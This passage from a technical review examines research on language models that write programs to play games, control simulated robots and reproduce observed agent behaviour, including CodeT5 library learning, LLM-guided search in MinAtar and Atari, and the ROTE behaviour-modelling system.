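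Jin and Rinard tested whether the model had learned what the operations do or only which ones tend to follow each other. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal values, which way the robot would be facing after the part of the program written so far. At the start of the language model's training, the classifier was right 25% of the time, which is chance for four directions. Its accuracy rose as the model trained, and was closely correlated with the model's ability to write correct programs ($R^2=0.968$). The model's correct programs were also shorter on average than the random ones it had trained on, so a model does not necessarily copy the needless length of its training data.

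This study supports the complaint about LibT5's data only in part. It shows that a million programs are enough for a simple language, not that 50,000 are too few. The simple language is also tiny. There are only

$$5+5^2+\cdots+5^8=488{,}280$$

different programs of up to eight operations, and just 155 of up to three, so many of the short test programs must have occurred in training with other grids. The cut-down maze language already has 678,387 programs with at most two `if`s, and a model for it also has to work out which cells matter. By that standard, the maze may need far more than a million.

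However, the model trains on 50,000 programs in each round, not in total. In the algorithm in Eberhardinger and colleagues' workshop paper, the same model continues training on new programs at every length. Going from 5 steps to 30 one step at a time would take 26 rounds and 1.3 million programs, although the language changes along the way. Training the same model on different amounts of data would show more directly whether the amount of data was the problem.

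### Opposite results in the same maze

The two papers of 2023, as mentioned earlier, rank the methods in opposite order. In the workshop paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues report that even CodeT5 without a library beat enumeration and DreamCoder "by a large margin", while in the conference paper the searches matched pieces almost twice as long as the language models did. The maze was the same, and the settings compare as follows:

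| | Workshop paper | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for the searches | 720 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Random programs per round for the language models | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Longest run of a random program | 50 steps | 60 steps |
| Programs written per sub-trajectory | 100 | 100 |
| Random programs for DreamCoder's network | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Inputs of `eq-obj?` | any two objects | a cell and an object |
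| Coordinates | 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 |
| Length of the first pieces | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Moves to longer pieces | after every round | once 10% have a match |
| Stops | when the library no longer grows | after two rounds in a row without moving on |

The time limit was the same in both papers, so it cannot explain the reversal. The language models' settings barely changed, and the length of the pieces they could match seems to have barely changed too. LibT5 matched pieces of up to 30 steps in the workshop paper. The longest match in the conference paper was about 50 steps, and if a search found it in the maze, the language models matched pieces somewhat more than half that long. Most of the reversal would then come from better searches rather than worse language models.

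The smaller training set for DreamCoder's network is not a good candidate, since plain enumeration has no network and overtook the language models too. The change to `eq-obj?` is more promising, because it ruled out comparisons of two constants, such as `wall` with `wall`. Suppose that in the workshop language each input is equally likely to be one of the three constants or a call to `get`, with five values for each coordinate. A particular comparison of two constants then has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, while a test for a wall in front of the agent has a probability of

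$$\frac14\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac15\cdot\frac14=\frac1{400}.$$

An enumerator therefore assigns each pointless comparison 25 times the probability of this useful one and tries it sooner. On a straight stretch, the first matching program is `forward`, and versions of `forward` wrapped in pointless conditions can fill the other four of the five places for matching programs, which leaves library learning with nothing useful to extract.

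The curriculum may have added to the effect. In the workshop version, training ended after one round without new functions, so a search that found only poor programs at first could stop with very few functions in its library. The conference version gave the search a second round at the same length and began with easier pieces.

Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers did not change the language and the curriculum separately. The one about types has some independent support, since Eberhardinger and colleagues found in 2024 that stricter types remove unnecessary conditions and make programs shorter. But stricter types should also have improved the random programs on which CodeT5 trained, and the language models did not visibly benefit. Something else may have limited them, perhaps the length of the prompts or the number of attempts, which was 100.

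In the conference paper, Eberhardinger and colleagues relate the searches' success in the maze to its small field of view. That could explain why the searches did better in the maze than in the games, but not why the same searches were outperformed a few months earlier in a maze with the same view.

Later evidence supports the conference ranking more than the workshop one. When Eberhardinger and colleagues tested evolution in 2024, enumeration and DreamCoder were again well ahead of both language models. The same group ran that comparison with a similar programming language, so it is not an independent replication. Still, the workshop result looks like the exception, probably more because its programming language put the searches at a disadvantage than because of any strength of CodeT5.

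### More functions, worse results in the games

The library hurt the language model in Asterix and Space Invaders. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. After the language had grown, the model could no longer solve tasks that it could solve in an early round. LibT5 also failed on longer pieces that CodeT5 could match.

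The researchers' method of generating training data makes this explanation plausible. All primitives and library functions have the same probability, so each new function takes up part of the training set. For example, if the language starts with four ways to produce an action and the library adds eight functions that return one, two thirds of the random programs begin with a library function. The model then trains on a smaller share of simple programs and a larger share of complicated ones, which is consistent with the overcomplicated programs that the researchers saw in Space Invaders. CodeT5 without a library does not have this problem because it trains on the same language in every round. However, the researchers did not test the explanation, for example by keeping some of the earlier programs in the training set. LibT5 also beat CodeT5 in the maze, even though its language grew there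 too.

Eberhardinger and colleagues conclude that language models may be useful for larger observations, since CodeT5 did about as well as the searches in the games after doing much worse in the maze. But CodeT5 could write 500 programs per piece in the games, up from 100 in the maze, while the searches' time limit stayed at 720 seconds. If each program had a 0.1% chance of success, the extra attempts alone would raise the chance of finding a match from 10% to 39%. Some of CodeT5's improvement on the larger grids may therefore come from the extra attempts.

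## Large language models that write game-playing programs

CodeT5 had to be trained on random programs to write in an unfamiliar language, but a large language model can already write Python because its training data included it. Researchers can therefore describe a game and ask for a whole program. The program can contain loops, arithmetic, helper functions and memory, and researchers don't have to list the primitives first.

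Researchers want these programs to score well, not to copy an agent. Most of the studies involve no trained agent, and where a neural network appears, it is usually a baseline for the program to beat.

### What Python adds

The test for an enemy in the top row, which takes ten comparisons in the custom language of 2023, is just `"enemy" in grid[0]` in Python. Loops go further, because they let a program predict. In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to where the ball will come down. This function, an illustration, works out the column:

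```python
def landing_column(x, y, dx, paddle_row):
    while y < paddle_row:
        if not 0 <= x + dx <= 9:
            dx = -dx
        x = x + dx
        y = y + 1
    return x
```

It follows a falling ball one row at a time and reverses the ball's sideways direction at the walls. A program in the custom language would need a separate case for each position and direction of the ball.

In *From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024), the best Breakout program simulates the ball in much this way. The best Freeway program steers a chicken across a road and moves it forward only if the three cells ahead are empty. In Seaquest, a submarine game, only one of the 11 language models tested wrote several helper functions to check whether the submarine could shoot an enemy, and that model's program scored highest.

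The researchers still supplied part of the vocabulary by converting each MinAtar grid into words such as "brick" and "paddle", and they described the rules, the objective and the possible actions in the prompt. The language model's training data may also have included descriptions of the original Atari games. The model therefore has far more information to work from than an enumerative search with a list of cell tests.

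### Prompt, run, revise

The search in *From Code to Play* is a form of hill climbing, which keeps one best solution and replaces it only when a new one scores higher. It works as follows:

1. The system sends the language model a prompt with the description of the game and its starting position.
2. The model returns a function that takes the current state and returns an action.
3. If the function cannot run, the system asks the model to repair it. Each iteration allows three queries in total.
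4. The system runs the function in a separate process, which it can stop if the program gets stuck in an endless loop.
5. The program plays the game, for 50 episodes in MinAtar, and its reward becomes its score.
6. If the score is the highest so far, the system keeps the program. The next prompt contains the best program, its score and a record of its actions, and asks for an improvement. If the program crashed while playing, the prompt includes the error message.

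For each task and model, the researchers ran ten independent trials of ten such iterations each. The total of 100 iterations per game is about the number of programs CodeT5 wrote for a single sub-trajectory.

The benchmark has 29 tasks: five MinAtar games, ten levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, steering a spaceship, generating mazes, and 12 tabletop games. The 11 models date from July 2024 to March 2025. The best MinAtar programs scored as follows:

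| Game | Best score | Model | Same model's average over ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5.73 | o1-mini | 1.49 |
| Freeway | 10.05 | GPT-4o | 7.75 |
| Breakout | 21.81 | o1-mini | 8.58 |
| Asterix | 11.37 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.52 |
| Space Invaders | 29.07 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.38 |

Eberhardinger and colleagues describe these scores as comparable to those of some of the neural agents that MinAtar's makers trained, and better than all of them in Breakout. In the other four games, the programs may score well below some of the neural agents, but the paper doesn't include the neural scores needed to check.

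They also contrast the results with the group's 2023 work on explanation, which covered only short sub-trajectories in some of the same games, and conclude that language models can overcome the combinatorial explosion of the earlier search. That conclusion is fair for writing programs that play, but playing leaves much more freedom than explaining. Suppose that two actions are equally good in 10 of 50 steps. A program that plays for reward can then choose any of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally good sequences, while an explanation has to reproduce the one sequence the agent chose. Another difference is that the 2023 searches received no description of the rules.

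### Ten short searches or one long one

The ten trials of a single model often produced very different programs. For instance, GPT-4o mini wrote the second-best Space Invaders program of any model, which scored 27.45, but the model's ten trials averaged 6.95.

This spread makes restarts valuable. If the scores of the trials followed a normal distribution, the best of ten would on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Space Invaders, with a mean of 22.38 and a standard deviation of 5.04, this gives

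$$22.38+1.54\cdot 5.04\approx 30.1,$$

close to the 29.07 that the model actually reached.

To test longer searches, Eberhardinger and colleagues ran ten trials of 1,000 iterations for each MinAtar game, apparently with the open model Llama 3.1 70B. The best trial beat every earlier score in Seaquest and Space Invaders and came close to the best in Breakout. In Asterix, the reward nearly doubled but stayed below the best, and in Freeway it did not improve. Most games again showed large differences between trials. The researchers conclude that several short searches are better than one long one, but that harder games such as Seaquest need more iterations.

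This advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't compare many short trials with a few long ones using the same total number of iterations, such as 1,000 trials of ten iterations against ten trials of 1,000. The tabletop games provide some further support for the advice. The first working program in a trial won about as often as a later one, so the revisions often didn't help.

### Unfamiliar code and harder games

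The models' advantage shrank when they had to use unfamiliar code. The tabletop games run in a research framework written in Java, with its own classes for objects such as decks of cards. Because these games are complicated, the models only had to write a function that estimates how good a position is, which a standard search algorithm then used to choose moves. In eight card games, at most 35% of the iterations produced working code. Many models called `Deck.size()`, the usual name in Java, although the prompt gave the method's name as `Deck.getSize()`.

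Still, in 10 of the 12 games, at least one model wrote a function that reliably beat a baseline player that relies on the game's own score.

The single-player tasks exposed a weakness in planning. In *Baba Is You*, players change the rules by pushing word blocks around. Every model solved each of the three levels where the existing rules were enough at least once, except GPT-4o mini, which never solved level 4. No model solved levels 3 and 5, which require creating a new rule. In the spaceship task, the ship has to reach a target and stop there. The prompt suggested suitable search algorithms, but no program stopped the ship at the target in all five test episodes.

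### Python first, then the custom language

Liu and colleagues found a way to use a model's knowledge of Python to produce programs in a custom language. Their system, LLM-GS, writes programs for Karel, the grid robot also used to test LEAPS. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and writes a Python program using functions such as `frontIsClear()` and `turnLeft()`. A converter then translates the program into the Karel language. GPT-4 also writes its own translation in case the converter fails.

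On the Snake task, only 30% of the programs were valid when GPT-4 wrote directly in the Karel language, compared with 99% when it wrote in Python first and the programs were then converted to Karel. However, the prompt forbids variables and additional functions, which Karel lacks, so the programs can't use much of what Python offers.

The language model supplies only the starting points. LLM-GS ranks its programs by reward and improves them by hill climbing with random edits, which replace one part of a program with newly generated code. At each step it tries $k$ edited versions, where

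$$\log_2 k=(1-r)\log_2 32+r\log_2 2048,$$

and $r$ rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget. The search therefore begins with 32 versions per step, reaches 256 when $r$ is one half, and ends with 2,048. A good starting program may need only a few small edits, so it makes sense to test few versions at first and widen the search if that fails.

The reduction in program evaluations was largest on DoorKey, where the robot must pick up a key in one room to open the door to another. GPT-4's programs had the right two stages but navigated badly, earning about half of the full reward. Random edits fixed the navigation within about 50,000 evaluations, while the older methods had not solved the task after a million. Each evaluation runs the program on 32 versions of the task, so the search needed about 1.6 million runs, while the older methods would need more than 32 million. The same search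 was much less efficient when Liu and colleagues started it from random programs.

Language models have also helped local search in a more complex game, the small real-time strategy game MicroRTS. According to Eberhardinger and colleagues' summary of Sadmine, Baier and Lelis (2024), starting the search from programs written by language models led to better solutions sooner and improved the final programs.

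Liu and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to revise its own DoorKey programs, with feedback that ranged from none to a trace of each executed line. The programs stopped improving after the second of five rounds. However, GPT-4 wrote only 32 programs per round, or 160 in total, while the random edits produced 50,000. The experiment therefore shows that many edits that take little compute beat a few that take much more, but it doesn't show that a language model is bad at revising programs.

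### Language models as mutation operators

The random mutations in the 2024 maze system could destroy a good program. A language model can instead read a program and its results, then write a changed version that keeps the parts that work.

Researchers have tried several ways of prompting a language model to change a program. *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) puts earlier programs in the prompt, named `policy_v0` and `policy_v1`, then adds the first line of the next version for the model to complete. *COvolve* (2026) asks for exactly one structural change and requires everything else to keep its meaning, so each mutation is small.

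*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of prompt on LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. FunSearch gives the language model a list of programs, ordered from worse to better, and asks it to continue the list. EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) has separate prompts for exploring new ideas, combining programs, and changing a program's structure or its numbers. EvoEngineer adds statistics from the test flights, a description of how the program failed, and hints about the task. The comparison also includes a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

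| Method | Calls to the language model | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO network | none | 214 | 60% |

Feedback about failures probably helps a language model revise programs, but EvoEngineer's prompts also contain hints from people, and Guo and colleagues did not test the two separately.

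The longer search beat the network on successful landings but not on average reward. A flight counts as a successful landing if it earns at least 200 points, so the 70% that succeeded contribute at least 140 points to the average of 143.6, and the other flights averaged at most 12. The advantage in landings is also small, amounting to one landing if these rates come from the ten test flights that the search used to score each program.

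The final program has 59 lines. The paper prints a simplified listing, which divides the descent into three phases by height. In every phase, the program first checks the vertical speed and fires the main engine if the craft is falling too fast, regardless of the craft's angle. If the craft were upside down, this would accelerate it toward the ground, a flaw that Videau also found in his own evolved landing program. The full program handles more cases and may avoid this, but a reader can spot the problem in the listing, which is an advantage over the network.

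*Code Evolution for Control* appeared in January 2026 but used GPT-4o, one of the models from the 2024 benchmark. It therefore provides evidence about prompts and search but not about newer models' abilities.

### Newer models in Atari and robot simulations

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that play six full Atari games. A separate tool turns each image into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and velocities. The language model writes a program, then revises it based on each episode the program plays, for 20 episodes in total.

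Every program was valid Python, and none crashed in 360 episodes. The models in *From Code to Play* produced runnable Python in 75% to 96% of cases, so the repair step has become less important, at least for tasks like these. Improving a working program remains difficult. Of the 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier program in the same run, and the best program typically appeared around the fifth episode. The system always revises the latest program, even if it is worse than an earlier one, and stores the best separately. Hill climbing would have returned to the best program before each revision, but Ahmed and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

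One revision in Pong raised the score from −8 to +18. The earlier program moved the paddle toward the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The new one predicts where the ball will be five steps later:

```python
predicted_ball_y = ball.y + ball.dy * lead_ticks
```

It also allows the paddle to be only 4 pixels off target instead of 8. Part of the credit for the improvement belongs to the people who wrote the prompt, because they warned the model that a program that acts on the present positions of objects will act too late, and recommended using velocities to predict where objects will be.

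The programs outscored PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. With 20 million steps, PPO did better in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the programs still scored higher in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps. These scores come from the best single episode of each run, so luck affects them more than it affects the 50-episode averages in *From Code to Play*.

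Simulated robots need precise numbers, which language models find hard to guess. For these tasks, Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write only the quantities that a controller should consider, such as the body's tilt or a regular rhythm. A separate search then fits the weights. The action at time $t$ is

$$a_t=\mathrm{clip}\bigl(W\hat\phi(o_t,t),\,a_{\min},\,a_{\max}\bigr),$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the list of quantities, scaled to comparable sizes, $W$ is the table of fitted weights, and "clip" keeps the result within the robot's limits. The search makes small random changes to $W$ and keeps the direction that raises the reward. Readers can understand the quantities from the code, but to understand an action they also have to work through the weights.

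On HalfCheetah, the controller made the robot run 213 metres in 1,000 steps. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it scored 1,155 but moved only 1.5 metres, because Hopper earns a reward for every step that it stays upright. Videau's evolved programs had exploited the same loophole.

### Playing from the screen

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, removed the ready-made list of objects. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, had to write programs that play from screenshots, so the programs also had to find the player and the obstacles in the image. A program may keep a memory $m_t$ between steps:

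$$(a_t,m_{t+1})=\pi(o_t,m_t).$$

This lets the program store information about things that are no longer on the screen, which the stateless maze programs could not do. The language model could try up to eight programs per task, each for one minute of play. It had no access to the official score, so it had to judge their success from the screenshots and logs.

Across 170 tasks in 34 games, the best program from each run made 47.8% of the possible progress on average, compared with 30.9% for a small neural network that Qiu and colleagues had trained to play directly. This comparison favors the programs, because the language model that wrote them is more than ten times as large as the network and had several attempts. On 31 of the tasks, the same language model also played by choosing every action itself. It made 26.5% of the possible progress, while the programs made 32.3%. This advantage is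 uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 percentage points.

The results support restarts more clearly. Qiu and colleagues gave the same total budget either to four independent runs or to a team of four that reviewed each other's programs halfway through. The best program from the independent runs averaged 65.2% progress, compared with 59.8% for the best from the team, presumably because the independent runs stayed more varied.

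Once a program exists, playing costs almost nothing. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote Python programs for 16 single-player text games, using up to 256 iterations for each. Compared with GPT-5.2 playing directly in its high-reasoning mode, the programs did better in three games, worse in five and equally well in eight. Having GPT-5.2 play, with and without high reasoning, cost the researchers about $640. They consider two-player games much harder for this method, because a good move depends on what the opponent will do.

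A language model's first control program is rarely good enough for a complicated robot task. *MEMENTO* (2026) evolves both the control program and the program that scores it. Without evolution, the language model's control programs failed in simulations of a robot arm and a household.

### Experiments between attempts

In most of these systems, the language model gets feedback on a program only when the system evaluates it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model run its own experiments first. Three language-model agents search in parallel and periodically exchange good programs. Before submitting a program for an official score, each agent can write up to ten test scripts, for example to measure where the program goes wrong.

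One task was to pack items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. In one run, the agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps too small for any item, so it wrote a rule that avoids such gaps and tuned the rule's numbers on its own examples. Its first submission used 5.4% more bins than a theoretical minimum, down from 6.6%.

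Peng and colleagues also ran the system without the test scripts and left everything else unchanged. With three different models, experiments reduced the excess bins by a further 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points. They also made the search several times as expensive, although the average cost per run never exceeded $4.50. Without experiments, the system did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve, an ordinary evolutionary search that asks a language model for one new program at a time, so the gain came from the experiments and not from letting an agent remember its earlier attempts.

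None of these tasks is a game, but a game-playing system could use experiments in the same way, for example to learn how a ball bounces before writing a program that predicts it. The method also worked when a program had to reproduce data instead of earning a high score. On 12 problems with known equations, AgenticEvolve recovered 11, some with negligible extra terms, and the version without experiments recovered six. Each method had only one run per problem.

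## Large language models that write programs to match observed behaviour

Language models can also write programs to copy a given agent's choices rather than to earn a high score. However, the evidence so far covers only short stretches of behaviour or behaviour that resembles a script. In the most direct test, a language model received 20 steps of a simple agent's behaviour and wrote programs that predicted about half of the agent's next ten actions.

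### Thirty programs and a weighted vote

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script. Someone who watches a pedestrian step into a crosswalk can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the pedestrian is going. In the paper's system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), a language model writes such scripts in Python. Unlike the maze programs of 2023, these programs can have internal states, so a program for a patrolling agent can store the patrol's current direction.

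ROTE starts from a recording of an agent's observations and actions. The language model can first describe the recording in words, although this step is optional. It then writes 30 programs that might have produced the recording. The prompt asks for short code and tells the model to assume that the agent has a few internal states and never acts at random. ROTE runs each program $\rho$ on the recording $\tau$ and weights it by Bayes' rule:

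$$p(\rho\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p(\rho)\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(a\mid s,\rho).$$

Here $p(\rho)$ is the probability the language model gave to the program's text while writing it. With $n$ possible actions, each factor in the product is $1-\epsilon$ if the program picks the agent's action and $\epsilon/(n-1)$ if it picks a different one. The noise rate $\epsilon$ allows for the agent sometimes acting differently from the program.

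Suppose there are five actions and $\epsilon=0.1$. A step that matches contributes a factor of 0.9 and a step that doesn't contributes 0.1/4 = 0.025, so each additional match multiplies a program's weight by 36. A program that matches three more steps than another gains a factor of

$$36^3=46{,}656.$$

With a noise rate of 0.5, each match would contribute a factor of only 4, and three matches a factor of 64. The noise rate therefore controls how quickly ROTE settles on one program.

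To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs on the current observation and adds up the weights of the programs that choose each action. Suppose three programs start with equal probability and match 18, 18 and 17 of 20 recorded steps. All three would have failed the 2023 matching test, but ROTE gives them weights of 49.3%, 49.3% and 1.4%. If the two better programs disagree about the next action, the third can break the tie.

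Jha and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when they kept only the most probable program instead of 10 or all 30. This is useful for explanation, since a reader wants a single program and a vote among 30 would be awkward.

They also found that shorter programs tended to be more accurate, and they point out that the likelihood does not include length. But length does affect $p(\rho)$, because a longer text usually has a lower probability. Good predictions can make up for this. In the example with five actions, four additional matches contribute a factor of about 1.7 million.

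### About half of the next ten actions

Most of the experiments use Construction, a 10×10 grid world with walls and coloured blocks. An agent can stay put, move in four directions, or pick up and put down blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten agents by hand and recorded 100 runs of 50 steps for each. Some patrol the walls or sweep the grid like a snake. Others use a search algorithm to find the shortest path to a block of a certain colour, then carry the block somewhere.

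The researchers also recruited ten people to act out the ten scripts without seeing the code. The third kind of subject was a household robot that does chores, such as tidying up toys, in a simulator called Partnr. A language model controls the robot by choosing among 19 actions, most of them high-level tools such as "explore" or "pick".

ROTE had three competitors. A neural network trained on 900 of the recorded runs predicted actions directly (in Partnr, a fine-tuned language model took its place). AutoToM uses a language model to guess an agent's goals and beliefs, and then works out which action would suit them. In the simplest baseline, a language model reads the observations and names the next action. The table gives the best result for each method that uses a language model, over three small models with 8 to 16 billion parameters:

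| Method | Scripted agents, next ten actions | People, next ten actions | Household robot, next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| Language model names the action | 34.0% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| AutoToM | 20.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Random guess | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.3% |

ROTE also outperformed the trained network in all three settings, and it outperformed every other method at predicting just the next action in Construction. In another test, the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new map and had ROTE predict its next ten actions using the programs from the old map. ROTE's accuracy dropped but stayed above that of the other methods, which is good evidence that the programs capture patterns more general than the recorded behaviour.

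ROTE's accuracy of 52.2% doesn't measure how many agents it explained well. ROTE could have found exactly the right program for half of the agents and a useless one for the rest, or it could have written programs that were each right about half of the time, which would leave no agent with a good explanation. The researchers also don't report how often a program matched all 20 observed steps, so readers can't compare ROTE directly with the searches of 2023.

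The sample programs printed with the study are not encouraging. One program for Construction has the agent pick up a block if it is standing on one, and otherwise choose at random among the unblocked moves. Another, for the household robot, chooses "explore" whenever that tool is available. If "explore" is always available, the program's rules for picking things up and putting them down never run. Such a program can predict well if the robot explores most of the time, but it doesn't explain how the robot tidies a room.

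Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to make the same predictions, and ROTE's accuracy was not significantly different from theirs. The comparison isn't quite even, because the people first saw three other runs of the same agent and predicted only five steps. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive routines, such as walking up and down. People were better at predicting a clockwise patrol and any behaviour with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

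To check whether ROTE's accuracy came only from repetitive behaviour, the researchers correlated it with how often an agent repeated itself. They call the correlations extremely low, but the one for returning to an earlier state was 0.303, so some of ROTE's success may come from agents that revisit the same states.

### Subjects that already follow a script

ROTE's scripted agents are programs with a few internal states, so a short program that matches their behaviour must exist. ROTE prompts the language model to look for this kind of program. There may be no such program for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because its actions may depend on many cells at once or on quirks of training that no short rule reproduces.

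People are a better test of ROTE than scripted agents, because they make mistakes and interpret instructions in different ways. Even though the people were acting out scripts, ROTE's ten-step accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower for them than for the scripted agents. In tests that varied how strictly the prompt imposed a state machine, the code that best modelled people was also looser than the code that best modelled the scripted agents.

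The household robot is the subject most like a trained network, since a neural network chooses its actions. However, its actions have names like "pick" and "place", its observations are text listing rooms and objects, and ROTE had to predict only one action per task. By contrast, an agent that plays Asterix chooses among raw movements on a grid of integers, perhaps a thousand times in a row.

ROTE's method would work on such an agent without changes, because it needs only observations and actions. The test could be more thorough than with people, since researchers can query a network in any state. The results show that a small language model can sometimes recover a simple rule from 20 steps when one exists, but not how often a trained policy has such a rule.

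### Puzzle answers, customer service and bug fixes

Three studies apply similar ideas to other kinds of behaviour. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) look for programs that explain wrong answers to puzzles. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat, Mohsin and Aali (2026) turn the work of a large language model into a program that guides smaller models. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compares the habits of agents that fix software bugs.

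| Study | Whose behaviour | Length | Score on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGris and colleagues | 1,387 people and two language models | one answer, without the steps that led to it | none for individual programs |
| Bhat and colleagues | Kimi-K3, a large language model | about seven segments per trace | 91.2%, 82.5% and 42.1% of new tasks solved, depending on the domain |
| Oderinwale | ten coding agents | 13 to 65 steps on average | 85.7% of runs traced to the right agent; 46% to 82% of next actions |

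LeGris and colleagues use a language model to write programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The researchers start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The language model is given this program and a person's wrong answer, and proposes changes to a few lines. The researchers run each changed program and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer exactly.

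This worked for 49.1% of people's wrong answers and 51.5% to 62.8% of the language models' wrong answers, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. Using a language model to propose the changes greatly reduced the search. On the 400 puzzles with solutions written by people, the researchers also tried every possible change to a single line, over 16 million changes or about 40,000 per puzzle. These reproduced 25.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 52.5% for the language model's proposals. Many errors need changes to more than one line, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

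All of these percentages are for answers the language model had already seen, so they are closer to the matching accuracy of 2023 than to a measure of prediction. The programs also may not be the rules people used. The researchers ran each program on the example grids the person had studied. For 77% of the wrong answers the programs could reproduce, they got every example wrong. Either people often settle on a rule that contradicts everything they have just seen, or many of these programs reach the same wrong answer in a different way. If a person slipped while applying the right rule, a program matching their answer would probably fail the examples too.

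Bhat and colleagues come closer to handling long sequences of behaviour. They had Kimi-K3 work through 553 practice tasks in online retail, telecom support and finding suitable software tools. They cut the successful traces into pieces, each containing a thought, a tool call, a message or a question, and grouped similar pieces automatically. Claude 5 Opus then wrote 37 small operations based on the groups, and a search assembled these operations and a set of rules into a program. With the program's help, the 8-billion-parameter model Granite-4.2-8B solved 91.2% of new telecom tasks, up from 43.0%. Guided runs on the telecom tasks took about 40 turns, much longer than the stretches that ROTE predicts.

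However, the program can solve a task differently from how Kimi-K3 would have, and the score of 91.2% does not measure agreement between the two. The researchers also discarded every trace in which Kimi-K3 failed, which makes sense for teaching a smaller model but removes the behaviour that most needs explaining. People also cannot read all of the program's logic, because each operation is a call to Granite-4.2-8B. The program makes over 100 of these calls per task, so a neural network still makes many of the decisions.

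Oderinwale finds recurring sequences of actions, such as searching the code, reading a file and editing it, and gives each sequence its own symbol. The method uses byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces a frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new one, and doesn't have a language model write programs. This resembles library learning, but the aim is to compare agents. A classifier that uses these sequences traced 85.7% of unseen runs to the right agent, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

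Recognizing an agent is much easier than predicting its actions. An agent based on Claude 4 had the longest runs, averaging 65 steps. Its next action was predictable 61% of the time, but a simple baseline already reached 51%, and 60% of the agent's transitions between actions were from reading one file to reading another.

A program could improve on the next-action predictor for Agentless, a system that sends a language model through a fixed procedure. All of Agentless's runs have 13 steps and apparently compress to the same single symbol, so a list of 13 actions would predict every run. The next-action predictor reached only 82%, presumably because it doesn't track how many steps the agent has taken, which a program could do with a counter.

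None of these studies directly tests the central question by having a language model write a program to match the runs of a neural network that learned a maze or a game by reinforcement learning. Some of the language models involved were themselves trained partly by reinforcement learning. One of Oderinwale's coding agents, for example, uses DeepSeek-R1, which the study lists as a product of such training. But the result there is also a profile of habits, not a program that chooses the same actions.

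### Reading a thousand steps

A run of 1,000 steps on a 10×10 grid contains 100,000 cells, and the language model has to find the few that matter. ROTE avoids this problem by using only 20 steps. Its small language models could not fit even the three additional runs that people saw into their context windows, which limit how much text a model can process at once.

Larger models can take in more text but may still miss relevant information in it. Oderinwale asked six language models to find runs with certain patterns, such as an agent reading several files before its first edit or never running a test. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of 0.278, where 1 is perfect and both missed and mistaken matches lower the score. A simple structural query scored 1.0, though this is less impressive because the same kind of query defined the right answers. The query took about a millionth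 of a second per decision, while the models took around a second.

Summarizing the recording first, an obvious remedy, can leave out the details that distinguish one agent from another. In Construction, ROTE did slightly better with a written summary than without one, though the difference was within the margin of error. In the household simulator, adding the summary reduced ROTE's accuracy from 53.7% to 16.0%. Jha and colleagues also print a summary in which the language model concludes that a patrolling agent is exploring at random. A program based on that summary would have had little chance of describing the patrol.

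In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) handle long recordings better by having the language model write code that reads them. Their system learns to drive a simulated racing car from one human demonstration. The language model writes a program with named quantities, such as the distance from the centre of the track, and a standard training procedure fits the program's numbers to the demonstration. The system then runs the program for 1,000 steps and records every quantity at each step in a table.

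The language model writes short tests, a computer runs them on all 1,000 rows of this table, and the model receives only the results. One test counted how often the program steered back toward the centre when the car was off the track. The program did so in only 11 of the 74 off-track steps (14.9%). In response, the language model added a rule that steers more strongly once the car has left the track.

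On average, a round of revision with these tests took 26,000 input tokens, compared with 110,100 when the language model read the whole table. The model wrote about twice as much with the tests, but still used half as many tokens in total. The program's score was also steadier with the tests, staying above 839 throughout. With the full table, it fell to 415 after the second revision before recovering.

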